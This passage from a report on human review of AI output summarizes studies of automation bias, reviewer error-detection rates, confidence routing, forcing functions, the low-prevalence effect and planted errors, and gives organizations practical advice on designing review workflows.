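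Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. When Sonnet favored a wrong answer but also suggested the right one, people who picked one of its suggestions chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% on the preference questions. They did not know which answer Sonnet favored, so they may have found the same answer convincing themselves.

The subtask method was meant to leave the uncertain parts to people. On questions about different cultures, however, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions, so people mostly reviewed its work instead of contributing their own.

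On one set of tasks, suggested answers and subtasks made people worse at rejecting unsafe plans for a household robot. People correctly rejected 89.7% of the detailed but unsafe plans without help, 84.9% with subtasks, and 81.2% with suggested answers. They did become better at approving the safe plans.

#### How far to trust the comparison

These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records do not establish that they assigned people to conditions at random. The groups may have differed in ability or effort, so the help may not have caused the whole drop.

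The researchers also judged each model by answers it gave on its own, which could differ from the advice people saw. On the factual and cultural questions, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when helping people. This may partly explain why suggested answers lowered accuracy on the factual questions by 26 points. By contrast, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions, based on legislation and medical sources, about when to treat groups of people differently.

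A single reviewer would probably do worse than these groups of three. On the factual questions in the test set, individuals without help were right 71% of the time, while the most common answer among three people was right 80% of the time.

### People and models make different mistakes

People can catch some errors that a second model would miss. In Shi and colleagues' study, the errors of people working without help had a correlation of about 0.41 with those of either Sonnet or Gemini, while the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.60 with each other. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical. A person and a model together are worth about 1.4 independent votes, and the two models about 1.25, by the formula Kohli applied to panels of model judges.

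In one group of robot tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only 2 that people accepted. But people also wrongly refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet wrongly refused only 1 that people accepted. Adding a person would catch many of Sonnet's dangerous mistakes but also block some harmless tasks.

Someone who always knew whether to believe Sonnet or the people would have been right on 78.0% of all questions, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. In practice it is hard to know which to believe. When only one of them was right, it was Sonnet 55% of the time, so always siding with the people would have lowered accuracy. The researchers tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence scores and pairings of people with models. Even the best rule for each combination did 0.3 points worse on average than relying on whichever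 was better, the people or the model.

Disagreement between the person and the model is still a useful flag, because a company can investigate further instead of choosing one of the two answers.

### Experts and planted errors

The people in Shi and colleagues' study answered questions themselves, so their accuracy is not quite a detection rate. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, measured detection directly by planting errors in AI output. Their AI system scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience did the following for 12 videos:

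1. They watched each video and gave their own scores without seeing the AI's.
2. They saw the AI's scores and reasons, and rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5.
3. They could then change their own scores.

The researchers changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong and told them to verify its scores, but did not mention the planted errors. An error counted as caught if an expert rated agreement at 1 or 2.

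| AI score shown to the experts | Share the experts disagreed with |
|---|---:|
| Correct score (80 scores) | 10% |
| Planted error (26 scores) | 44% |
| Planted error, too generous (9 scores) | 51% |
| Planted error, too harsh (17 scores) | 40% |

The experts disagreed with 44% of the wrong scores (the detection rate) and 10% of the correct ones (the false alarm rate), so they were clearly doing more than guessing. But they still missed more than half the errors, even though they had been warned to check and had already recorded their own scores. The cutoff was fairly strict, because an expert who felt neutral about a wrong score counted as missing it.

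Experts who missed an error usually didn't adopt it. They changed their own score in 21% of cases where they were shown a planted error, and 17% of those changes moved towards the false score. Dong and colleagues note that experts often recognized a bad AI score without revising their own. This isn't necessarily a failure, since an expert whose original score was right had nothing to revise. But in a workplace where the AI's output goes ahead unless someone objects, an expert who recognized an error and said nothing would let it through.

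The 44% could also be too high for other kinds of error. Dong and colleagues left out planted errors that experts could not verify from the video alone. Experts could completely miss an error when spotting it required outside knowledge. One biology video wrongly said that cells copy their DNA during the first stage of meiosis, when they do so earlier. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the AI flagged it.

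### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medical experiments show how far a wrong suggestion can pull even an experienced professional. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale for breast scans, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. José Daniel Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, gives the results by experience:

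| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would see little benefit from experience. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced group was right more than twice as often as the least experienced group, but still less than half the time.

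No real AI system produced the suggestions, and the readings did not affect patients. The table also compares different mammograms, so it does not show how the radiologists would have rated the 12 difficult ones without suggestions. According to the review, the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of a system in clinical use. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice misleads radiologists, but it does not show how many errors they would miss at work.

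The review describes another experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a general difficulty with rejecting advice when unsure.

#### When the AI misses something

Doctors can also miss a problem because an AI system didn't flag it. In an eye-tracking study, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of breast scans with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers typically found 71% when working alone and 39% with the AI. The same readers saw the same scans in both conditions, so this comparison is more direct than the one in Dratsch and colleagues' study.

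The study tested a small number of readers, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. The result still matters when an AI is used to mark suspicious areas, because if doctors look less carefully at unmarked areas, they can miss cancers they would have found without the AI.

#### Doctors with training in AI

AI mistakes can mislead physicians even after they have been taught about AI. In a randomized trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six written cases and could choose to consult a language model. For half the physicians, researchers inserted serious errors into the model's advice on three cases. These physicians reasoned less accurately than those who received the unmodified advice.

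The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead trained doctors, but it cannot show whether the course reduced the harm because it had no untrained group for comparison. A hospital could reasonably offer such training, as long as it does not treat a certificate as evidence that its doctors will catch the model's errors.

### When expert review works well

Some trials show clear benefits from giving experts AI help. The benefits are largest when the AI is usually right, but it then makes few mistakes, so it is harder to learn from these trials how people handle them.

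#### Cardiologists with AMIE

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google built on a language model, using the records of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists assessed each patient, and the researchers randomly chose which of them could read AMIE's assessment and ask it questions. Both could see the original scans and test data. Specialists then judged the assessments without knowing which cardiologist had used AMIE.

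For 107 patients, the specialists found clinically significant errors in 14 assessments made with AMIE (13.1%) and 26 made without it (24.3%). Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assessments made with AMIE and 37.4% of those made without it.

In 6.5% of cases, the cardiologists reported a hallucination that was probably clinically significant. In one case, AMIE described an abnormality of the heart muscle that the scan report did not mention, and it withdrew the claim when the cardiologist asked about it. The count includes only hallucinations that a cardiologist noticed, so it does not establish O'Sullivan and colleagues' claim that hallucinations "are most often identified" when a cardiologist supervises the model. If the cardiologists noticed 7 hallucinations, they caught 88% of them if they missed 1, but only half if they missed 7.

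The result therefore supports having cardiologists work with AMIE rather than alone in this setting. A hospital cannot use it to estimate how many of AMIE's errors its cardiologists would catch. The study used past records, so no cardiologist examined a patient or treated anyone on AMIE's advice.

#### Pathologists with PulmoFoundation

In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested PulmoFoundation, a model that classifies images of lung tissue but does not generate text. In the trial, eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases twice, once with the model's predictions and once without, in random order and at least four weeks apart. This gave 5,264 pairs of readings.

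Pathologists' average accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7% with the model. In 477 readings, the pathologist was wrong without the model and right with it. In 32 readings (0.6%), the pathologist was right without the model and wrong with it. This is a strong result for a hospital deciding whether to use the model.

The model's prediction was wrong in just 120 readings, the equivalent of 15 cases seen by all eight pathologists. Those readings turned out as follows:

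| Outcome when the prediction was wrong | Readings |
|---|---:|
| The pathologist gave the right diagnosis | 26 |
| The diagnosis matched the wrong prediction, and the pathologist had also been wrong without it | 81 |
| The diagnosis matched the wrong prediction, but the pathologist had been right without it | 12 |
| The pathologist gave a different wrong diagnosis | 1 |

The pathologists agreed with 77.5% of the wrong predictions. Automation bias doesn't explain all of this agreement, because in most of these readings they had been wrong without the model too. But for the same reason, the 0.6% figure is a poor measure of how well they resist bad advice. The pathologist had been right without the model in at most 39 of the 120 readings, and switched to the model's wrong answer in 12 of those, or at least 31%.

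In this trial, more than three quarters of the errors pathologists made with the model's help came from rejecting a correct prediction. Telling them to be more suspicious of the model could have done more harm than good, unless it made them better at distinguishing its correct predictions from its wrong ones. This could easily be different with a less accurate model.

#### What happened to patients later

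The strongest evidence on AI-supported review comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. According to Sánchez's review, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and did 44% less reading.

The researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screening rounds, many of which reviewers had missed at the earlier screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The trial shows that screening with AI did not lead to more of these cancers, but it did not measure how often radiologists overruled the AI when it was wrong.

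Physicians do not always benefit from a good model. In a trial with 50 physicians and six written cases, those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access may have scored lower than the model because they dismissed correct suggestions or asked poor questions, but the trial did not measure the reason. Checking a written diagnosis can take almost as much thought as making one, whereas a suspicious area on a scan is quick to inspect.

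### People without expert knowledge

Most people who use a chatbot are not experts in the subject they ask about. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes an experiment in which researchers at MIT and other institutions tested non-experts and primary care clinicians. The non-experts had to decide whether a mole was cancerous, while the clinicians had the harder task of listing the possible diagnoses for a skin disease.

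Non-experts and clinicians both became more accurate on average with AI help. The non-experts improved mostly by following the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They deferred most when a language model explained the prediction in ordinary words, and found vague or generic explanations more convincing. They were also more confident in their wrong answers when they had such an explanation. The clinicians were much better at resisting incorrect advice.

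Wrong predictions lowered the non-experts' accuracy more than right ones raised it. If a wrong prediction lowers accuracy by 30 points and a right one raises it by 10, for example, AI help improves average accuracy only when the model is right more than 75% of the time. The model in the experiment was right often enough to raise the average, so the average alone would not have shown the harm from wrong predictions.

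Zewe's article gives no detection rates, and the two groups did different tasks, so the size of the difference between them is unclear. A clinician judging moles might rely on the AI more or less than a clinician listing possible diagnoses.

#### What overreliance looks like

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), Liu, Zhou and colleagues recorded how 77 people used a chatbot based on GPT-4 to solve a quiz, summarize an article and plan a trip. The researchers inserted plausible false information into the chatbot's answers and measured how much of it influenced the participants' final work.

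People who relied less on the false information tended to read the task carefully before starting and to edit text after pasting it. Those who relied on it more tended to skip the instructions, copy whole sections and keep returning to the chatbot's answers. Some doubted the false information but accepted it anyway, because they checked it by asking the same chatbot a follow-up question.

These patterns are correlations. Someone who knows little about the subject may both copy more text and miss more errors, in which case a ban on copying would not help much. The participants were mostly young people from two universities, and the researchers set a time limit and told them to use the chatbot. People who are free to ignore a chatbot might behave differently.

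#### Customers, patients and company chatbots

To catch an error in a chatbot's answer, a customer has to doubt the answer, check it successfully and then act on the result. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) calls these steps skepticism, verification and reliance, and reviews studies of each. The customer who received a wrong quote from Revolut's assistant could have failed at any of them. For example, the customer might have had no reason to doubt the fee, or might have looked it up on a page that did not mention the waiver.

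Nearly all the studies measured the last step, whether people used the wrong information, but more than half examined neither of the first two steps. Those studies cannot show whether people failed to notice a problem or noticed it but could not resolve it. The difference matters because a customer who never doubts an answer will not click on a link to the policy, however clear the policy is.

The review also shows why satisfaction surveys are a poor substitute for measuring errors. In one experiment, people chose a car using either a language model or ordinary search. Those who used the language model reported a better experience, even when its mistakes made their decisions less accurate. In another, members of the public tried to identify medical conditions with the help of leading models. They succeeded less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people using their usual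 resources.

Blanchard and colleagues point out that direct studies of customers using a real company's chatbot are rare. A company has no good published error-detection rate to use for its own customers, and the experiments give it little reason to assume that the rate is high.

### Expertise, evidence and difficulty

#### Expertise

Expertise helps most when it gives the reviewer an answer to compare with the AI's. In the MIT study, the people who deferred most to the AI were the least accurate without it. Clinicians could notice when a suggestion conflicted with a diagnosis they already had in mind, while many non-experts formed their first opinion from the suggestion.

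Less experienced people can still gain more on average. With PulmoFoundation, junior pathologists' accuracy rose by 12.5 points and senior pathologists' by 4.4. This is compatible with the results on wrong mammogram suggestions, because inexperienced reviewers benefit more from good advice but are also less able to recognize bad advice. A hospital that gives an accurate model to junior staff may reduce its total errors while making the model's own errors harder to catch.

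The expertise needed to catch an error can also be narrow. The teachers who accepted the wrong explanation of DNA copying knew about teaching, but at least one said they did not know enough biology to judge it. Someone with a job title such as "doctor" or "expert reviewer" may likewise be unable to check a particular claim.

#### Visible evidence

Blanchard and colleagues reported that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources or contained noticeable inconsistencies. Explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. An explanation can make an answer feel complete without giving the reader anything to check it against.

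The cardiologists using AMIE could open the patient's test results, which was better than having an explanation. In one case, AMIE did not have the test dates, and its output included the claim that two measurements of heart function contradicted each other and that one must be an error. A cardiologist checked the chart and found that the patient had received treatment between the two tests, so both were correct.

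Adding sources or explanations to an output does not always help reviewers catch more errors. The physicians who used CORA were least likely to resist a wrong answer when its citations seemed to support it. The clinicians in the MIT study did best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, perhaps because they could examine the image itself.

#### Difficulty

Small errors are harder to catch than large ones. In the teaching-video study, experts caught 29% of planted errors that changed a score by two points, 41% of those that changed it by three and 55% of those that changed it by four. A refund that is wrong by $26, for example, looks much less suspicious than one that is wrong by $900, but the smaller error can cost more in total if it happens often enough.

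How many errors reviewers catch also depends on how hard the case is. AI help can be most valuable on hard cases, as it was for the pathologists, but those are also the cases where reviewers are least able to tell that the AI is wrong. Different cases can be hard for people and for models. In the MIT study, the AI did better than people when signs of disease were subtle. People did much better when an image contained unusual symptoms or unrelated features, so they are more likely to catch an AI's mistakes in such images.

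Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether seeing an AI fail on an easy task makes people more careful. Each of the 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success.

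The average bid fell from $0.27 after one failure to $0.21 after five. Failures on simple diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than failures on complex ones. If the tool's success rate had stayed the same on the new diagrams, the expected reward would have fallen from $0.45 to $0.25, a much larger drop than in the bids. This comparison is rough because participants wrote their own instructions for the new diagrams and could expect different results.

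Anthis and colleagues measured participants' willingness to use the tool, not their ability to catch its errors. They also showed participants every failure, whereas in ordinary use people learn only from the errors they notice.

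## Setting up a review in which people keep catching errors

How many errors a reviewer catches depends partly on how the organization sets up the work, including which outputs it sends for review and what the reviewer sees on screen. The organization should judge any change to this setup by its effect on both the detection rate and the false alarm rate.

### Which outputs a person should see

A review is worth paying for when it saves more than it costs. Leaving aside false alarms, that means:

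(1 − p) × d × U > R

A review is worthwhile when (1 − p) × d × U > R, where p is the chance that the output is correct, d is the share of errors the reviewer catches, U is the cost of an undetected error and R is the cost of one review. Suppose a company uses a model to process refunds, and each review costs $5 and catches half of all errors. If the model is 98% likely to be right, a review prevents an average loss of $0.20 on a refund where a mistake would cost $20, and $20 on one where it would cost $2,000. The company should review only the second, although both have the same confidence score. If a mistake would cost $200, a review is worthwhile once the chance that the refund is right falls below 95%.

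In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested what happens when people review only the cases with low confidence scores. They collected 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model and built an AI fact-checker that searches the web and rates each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the level of agreement among the runs as its confidence score.

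| | AI fact-checker's accuracy | Accuracy of the human majority |
|---|---:|---:|
| All 1,918 sentences | 87.7% | 80.6% |
| The 280 sentences with confidence of 62% or less | 60.5% | 71.3% |

Using the human ratings for those 280 sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, but using them for every sentence would have lowered it to 80.6%. The researchers chose the threshold that worked best on these sentences, so the gain could be smaller on new ones.

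The gain was modest partly because nobody reviewed the other 1,638 sentences, which contained about 125 of the fact-checker's 236 mistakes. A company should therefore also review a random sample of its high-scoring outputs. This can show that the score has stopped working, for example after a change in the refund policy. It will catch few errors directly, since a random 5% of those 1,638 sentences would contain about six mistakes.

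### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion. In the simplest version, reviewers give their own answer first. In the example of the broken headphones, the reviewer would read the customer's message and record the reason for the return. The software would then compare that reason with the AI's and stop the refund if the two differed. This way, the reviewer doesn't have to notice the AI's mistake or decide to object to it.

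Experiments on forcing functions have had mixed results. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, describe a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which forcing functions reduced overreliance more than explanations did, though people tended to find the most effective versions frustrating. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), in a study where 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

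*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) tested when people searching mammograms should see the areas that software marks as suspicious. When participants searched first and saw the marks afterwards, they missed fewer cancers than when the marks appeared immediately, and did not raise more false alarms. Letting participants decide whether to see the marks worked less well, because few of them chose to.

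The questions reviewers have to answer also affect how much they over-rely on the AI. Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review an AI's plan for a piece of writing, along with the draft it produced. One group identified the assumptions behind the plan, another worked out what would happen if a step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to the mental effort, and combining the two exercises did not help further. However, participants thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so a company that relied on their preference would have chosen the less effective exercise.

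Forcing functions can also make people less willing to accept advice, whether right or wrong. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which 400 people solved logic and estimation problems with advice from a language model. The researchers tried adding a disclaimer, highlighting uncertain words, and giving advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some cases, but they generally did not make people better at telling good advice from bad.

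Reviewers who work out their own answer before seeing the AI's can still miss errors. The teachers who scored videos before seeing the AI's scores missed more than half the planted errors. Answering first also takes about as long as doing the task without AI, so it makes most sense where an error would have serious consequences or where the reviewer's part is short, such as reading one message.

### Evidence without a verdict

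An AI assistant can help a reviewer find evidence without suggesting a conclusion. Jain and colleagues compared ten versions of the rating screen, each with a different group of about 72 people. One group had no help, and the others saw different combinations of the fact-checker's search results, quotes from web pages, reasoning, verdict and confidence.

On the 280 low-confidence sentences, people who saw only search results and quotes were right more often than people without help when the fact-checker's verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%). When the verdict was wrong, the two groups did about equally well (64.0% against 61.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance). People who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong. Showing people two opposing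 arguments avoided this harm, but didn't help when the fact-checker was right.

The quotes may have been useful even when the verdict was wrong, because the fact-checker could find the right page but misread it. A hospital could separate the evidence from the verdict by showing a doctor the relevant test results and guideline passages first, and revealing the model's diagnosis only after the doctor has recorded their own.

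Physicians using CORA had trouble rejecting wrong answers with convincing citations, perhaps partly because they saw the answer and the evidence together, though the two studies used different tasks and people.

Combining the evidence display with routing by confidence raised accuracy on all 1,918 sentences to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people had no help. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because many of the people who saw the evidence could have taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, people without help had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and routing with their ratings reached 90.3%. By then, the evidence display no longer made a significant difference, and showing the full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy. A display that helps new reviewers can make experienced ones less accurate, so a company should test it again as its reviewers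 improve.

Evidence also has to be quick to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar pattern with suggested answers, which did not help when checking them was harder than answering the question. Quoting the paragraph that sets a fee is therefore more useful to a reviewer than linking to a 40-page policy.

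### What to tell reviewers

#### General warnings

Many chatbots display a line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomized trial of this line with 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student chose between two diagnoses for each of three written cases. The researchers then showed the student an argument for the other diagnosis, attributed the argument to ChatGPT, and let the student switch. Half the students saw the warning.

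Students switched 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. The trial is weaker evidence against warnings than its title suggests. The researchers wrote the cases so that both diagnoses were plausible, so switching was not necessarily a mistake. Students also rarely followed the advice even without a warning, which left little overreliance for the warning to reduce. The 95% range for the warning's effect runs from about halving the odds of switching to more than doubling them. The trial gives no reason to rely on a warning, but it cannot show how well one works on people who trust a chatbot too much.

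#### Verification buttons

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether people trust a chatbot less when they can check its answer. In their experiment, 477 people each sent one question to a health chatbot, which gave everyone false information. One answer claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Some participants saw only a small warning icon, some had to click a button to check the answer before continuing, some could click it if they wanted to, and some had no way to check.

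McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that nearly half of the people given a button to check the answer clicked it, and that trust fell only among those who did. A more conversational style made people trust the false answers more.

People who chose to click may have been more doubtful to begin with. Yazan (2026) found that people kept relying on wrong chatbot answers even when they could look for the right ones. Whether they checked depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, not on the answer. *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (Knor, Reiss and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment, in which prompts to verify an answer did not make people more likely to do so, and credible sources made them less likely.

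A compulsory check does not depend on people doubting the answer, but the Penn State experiment has two limitations. Each person asked only one question, and someone who has to click the same button 200 times a day may stop reading what it shows. Every answer was also false, so the experiment cannot show whether checking helps people tell right answers from wrong ones or just makes them trust the chatbot less. In a real system, the check would sometimes approve a wrong answer, which could make the error more convincing.

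#### Where the model tends to fail

Blanchard and colleagues think it is more promising to tell people which kinds of task the model gets wrong than to give general warnings, though they note that the evidence is limited. They describe a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of an AI system's typical failures helped people find its errors on three kinds of task.

A failure pattern is worth teaching to reviewers if it accounts for a large share of the model's errors and the model is often wrong when the pattern applies. Suppose rule checks leave 15 wrong refunds in every 1,000, and 12 of these come from 60 messages in which the customer reports a fault and also says they no longer want the item. Telling reviewers to read those 60 messages carefully gives them a chance to catch 80% of the remaining errors. Telling them to "watch out for complicated cases" would cover as many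 errors, but they would have far more messages to read carefully.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, taught 20 people the strengths and weaknesses of GPT-3.5. Before and after the lesson, participants said whether they would use the model for each of the same 20 multiple-choice questions. After the lesson, 18 of the 20 participants were better at predicting when the model would fail, and the average improvement was large.

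| Subject of the question | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The drop in some subjects seems to have happened because participants applied a description to questions it did not fit. The study had no group that repeated the questions without the lesson, and most participants were doctoral students in language technology or their friends. It also measured whether people could predict a failure, not whether they could catch a wrong answer. An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues used the same kind of questions and lessons and found that teaching did not make people more accurate when they worked with the model.

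There may also be less to teach about a better model. On a set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues looked for skills on which a model got at least a third of its answers wrong. GPT-3.5 had five, which accounted for 38% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11%. Most of GPT-4o's errors were on skills it usually got right, where a simple rule about when to distrust it would be less useful. A hospital might still teach a pattern with a much lower failure rate if the errors are dangerous.

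### Time and volume

Reviewers need enough time to do their checks. A reviewer who receives 400 refunds in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If comparing a refund with the customer's messages takes three minutes, the reviewer can properly check only 160, and the company must hire more people or send each reviewer fewer cases. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that people may accept a model's output without checking it when the task demands more time or attention than they have.

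No published trial seems to have given reviewers of AI output different workloads and measured how many errors they caught. A company can run its own by varying the daily quota and comparing detection rates. More time alone may not be enough, though, because rarely seeing errors can also make reviewers miss them.

#### The low-prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, even if they can take as long as they like. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with a simulated baggage check. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

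The effect also appears among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, secretly added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the 50 added cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed.

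Apart from the number of cancers, the two settings differed because the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful in the laboratory, where no patient was waiting for a result. The radiologists also raised slightly more false alarms there (27% against 20%), though this difference could be due to chance.

One explanation is that people who rarely find a target stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before reporting one. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses in their 60-person experiment to lapses of attention. In simple searches, some misses are hasty responses that people correct if they get the chance. Chen and Howe note that giving people this chance does not help in harder searches, and neither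 does forcing them to search for longer.

A particular kind of target can be rare even when targets in general are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a reviewer used to correcting wrong dates could overlook a rare kind of mistake in the same refund.

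No published experiment appears to have tested the low-prevalence effect with errors in AI output as the rare targets. Checking a refund or a medical summary involves reading and comparing rather than searching an image, so the effect could be weaker or stronger. The radiology results justify measuring the effect in AI review, but they don't show how large it would be there.

#### When a better model makes reviewers worse

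If the effect does apply to AI output, reducing a model's error rate would also reduce its reviewers' detection rate. The table uses invented detection rates to show how this could affect the errors that remain.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Errors | Detection rate | Undetected errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old model | 50 | 60% | 20 |
| Better model, same detection rate | 30 | 60% | 12 |
| Better model, lower detection rate | 30 | 30% | 21 |
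| Much better model, lower detection rate | 10 | 30% | 7 |

In the third row, the better model makes 40% fewer errors, but slightly more errors get through. A large enough improvement, however, always reduces the number that get through. With the old model, 20 errors got through, so a model that makes fewer than 20 is safer even if its reviewers catch none of them. The mammogram results also show that fewer errors can get through despite a higher miss rate. A 12% miss rate when half the scans show cancer means 60 missed cancers per 1,000 scans, while a 30% miss rate when 1% show cancer means only 3.

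Reviewers see errors more often when they are sent the cases with the lowest confidence scores. In Jain and colleagues' study, the fact-checker was wrong on about 12% of all sentences, but on almost 40% of the ones it was least confident about. This doesn't help reviewers catch errors with high confidence scores, and they may be especially likely to miss these errors if they see them only in an occasional random sample.

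#### Planting errors to keep reviewers alert

An organization can also make errors more common by adding some on purpose. Airports in many countries do something similar with Threat Image Projection, which inserts an image of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a real bag. A screener who reports the image learns immediately that it was a test. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), airports use the system mainly to train and monitor screeners, who must take further training if their monthly results fall below a set standard.

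Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. The students found more of the real Ts when the researchers added 50 trials with feedback, whether spread through the task or grouped in the middle. False alarms stayed at about 2% or less.

Later experiments showed that the benefit was mostly limited to targets like the planted ones. When the students were looking for both Ts and Os, planting more of one letter mainly helped them find that letter. The feedback seemed to matter less than the impression that targets were common. A company that plants only refunds with an extra zero may therefore make its reviewers better at spotting extra zeros but not at noticing that the AI misread a complaint. It should base planted errors on a range of real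 ones, including subtle mistakes that earlier reviewers missed.

Planted errors can also raise the false alarm rate. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Only one, bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback, helped people find more rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. Chen and Howe compared planted targets with the usual practice of having two people read each mammogram. They had one person read each image and used the time saved to add images with planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. With simulated tumors, people found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and they were no better at telling targets from non-targets. Chen and Howe decided not to recommend a clinical trial.

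The experiments had only about 14 people doing the initial readings, so they could have missed a modest benefit. But if planted errors only make people more willing to object, a company could get much the same result by telling reviewers to refer more cases to a colleague.

Planting errors takes work as well. If 10 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, raising the share of errors to 5% means adding about 42 outputs with planted errors. Someone has to write each one, and a reviewer has to read it. The system must also remove every planted error before anyone acts on it, including the ones that reviewers approve. Evans and colleagues had to create fictitious patients and keep those patients' results out of the official records. A company can also use the same planted errors to estimate how many real ones reviewers are likely to miss.

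### The power to reverse an output

A review prevents damage only if the reviewer can stop or undo the output in time. If a company pays refunds after one hour and reviewers take four hours to reach them, even a perfect reviewer will find mistakes only after the money has gone. The company can hold outputs that are hard to reverse for review, such as bank transfers and messages to the police, and release the others immediately. For example, reviewers can check a change to a customer's delivery address any time until shortly before the parcel leaves.

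Reviewers also need the authority to act on what they find. If approving an output takes one click but rejecting it requires a written report and a manager's signature, a busy reviewer has a reason to let doubtful outputs through. A company can instead ask for a short reason for either decision and check the decisions later.

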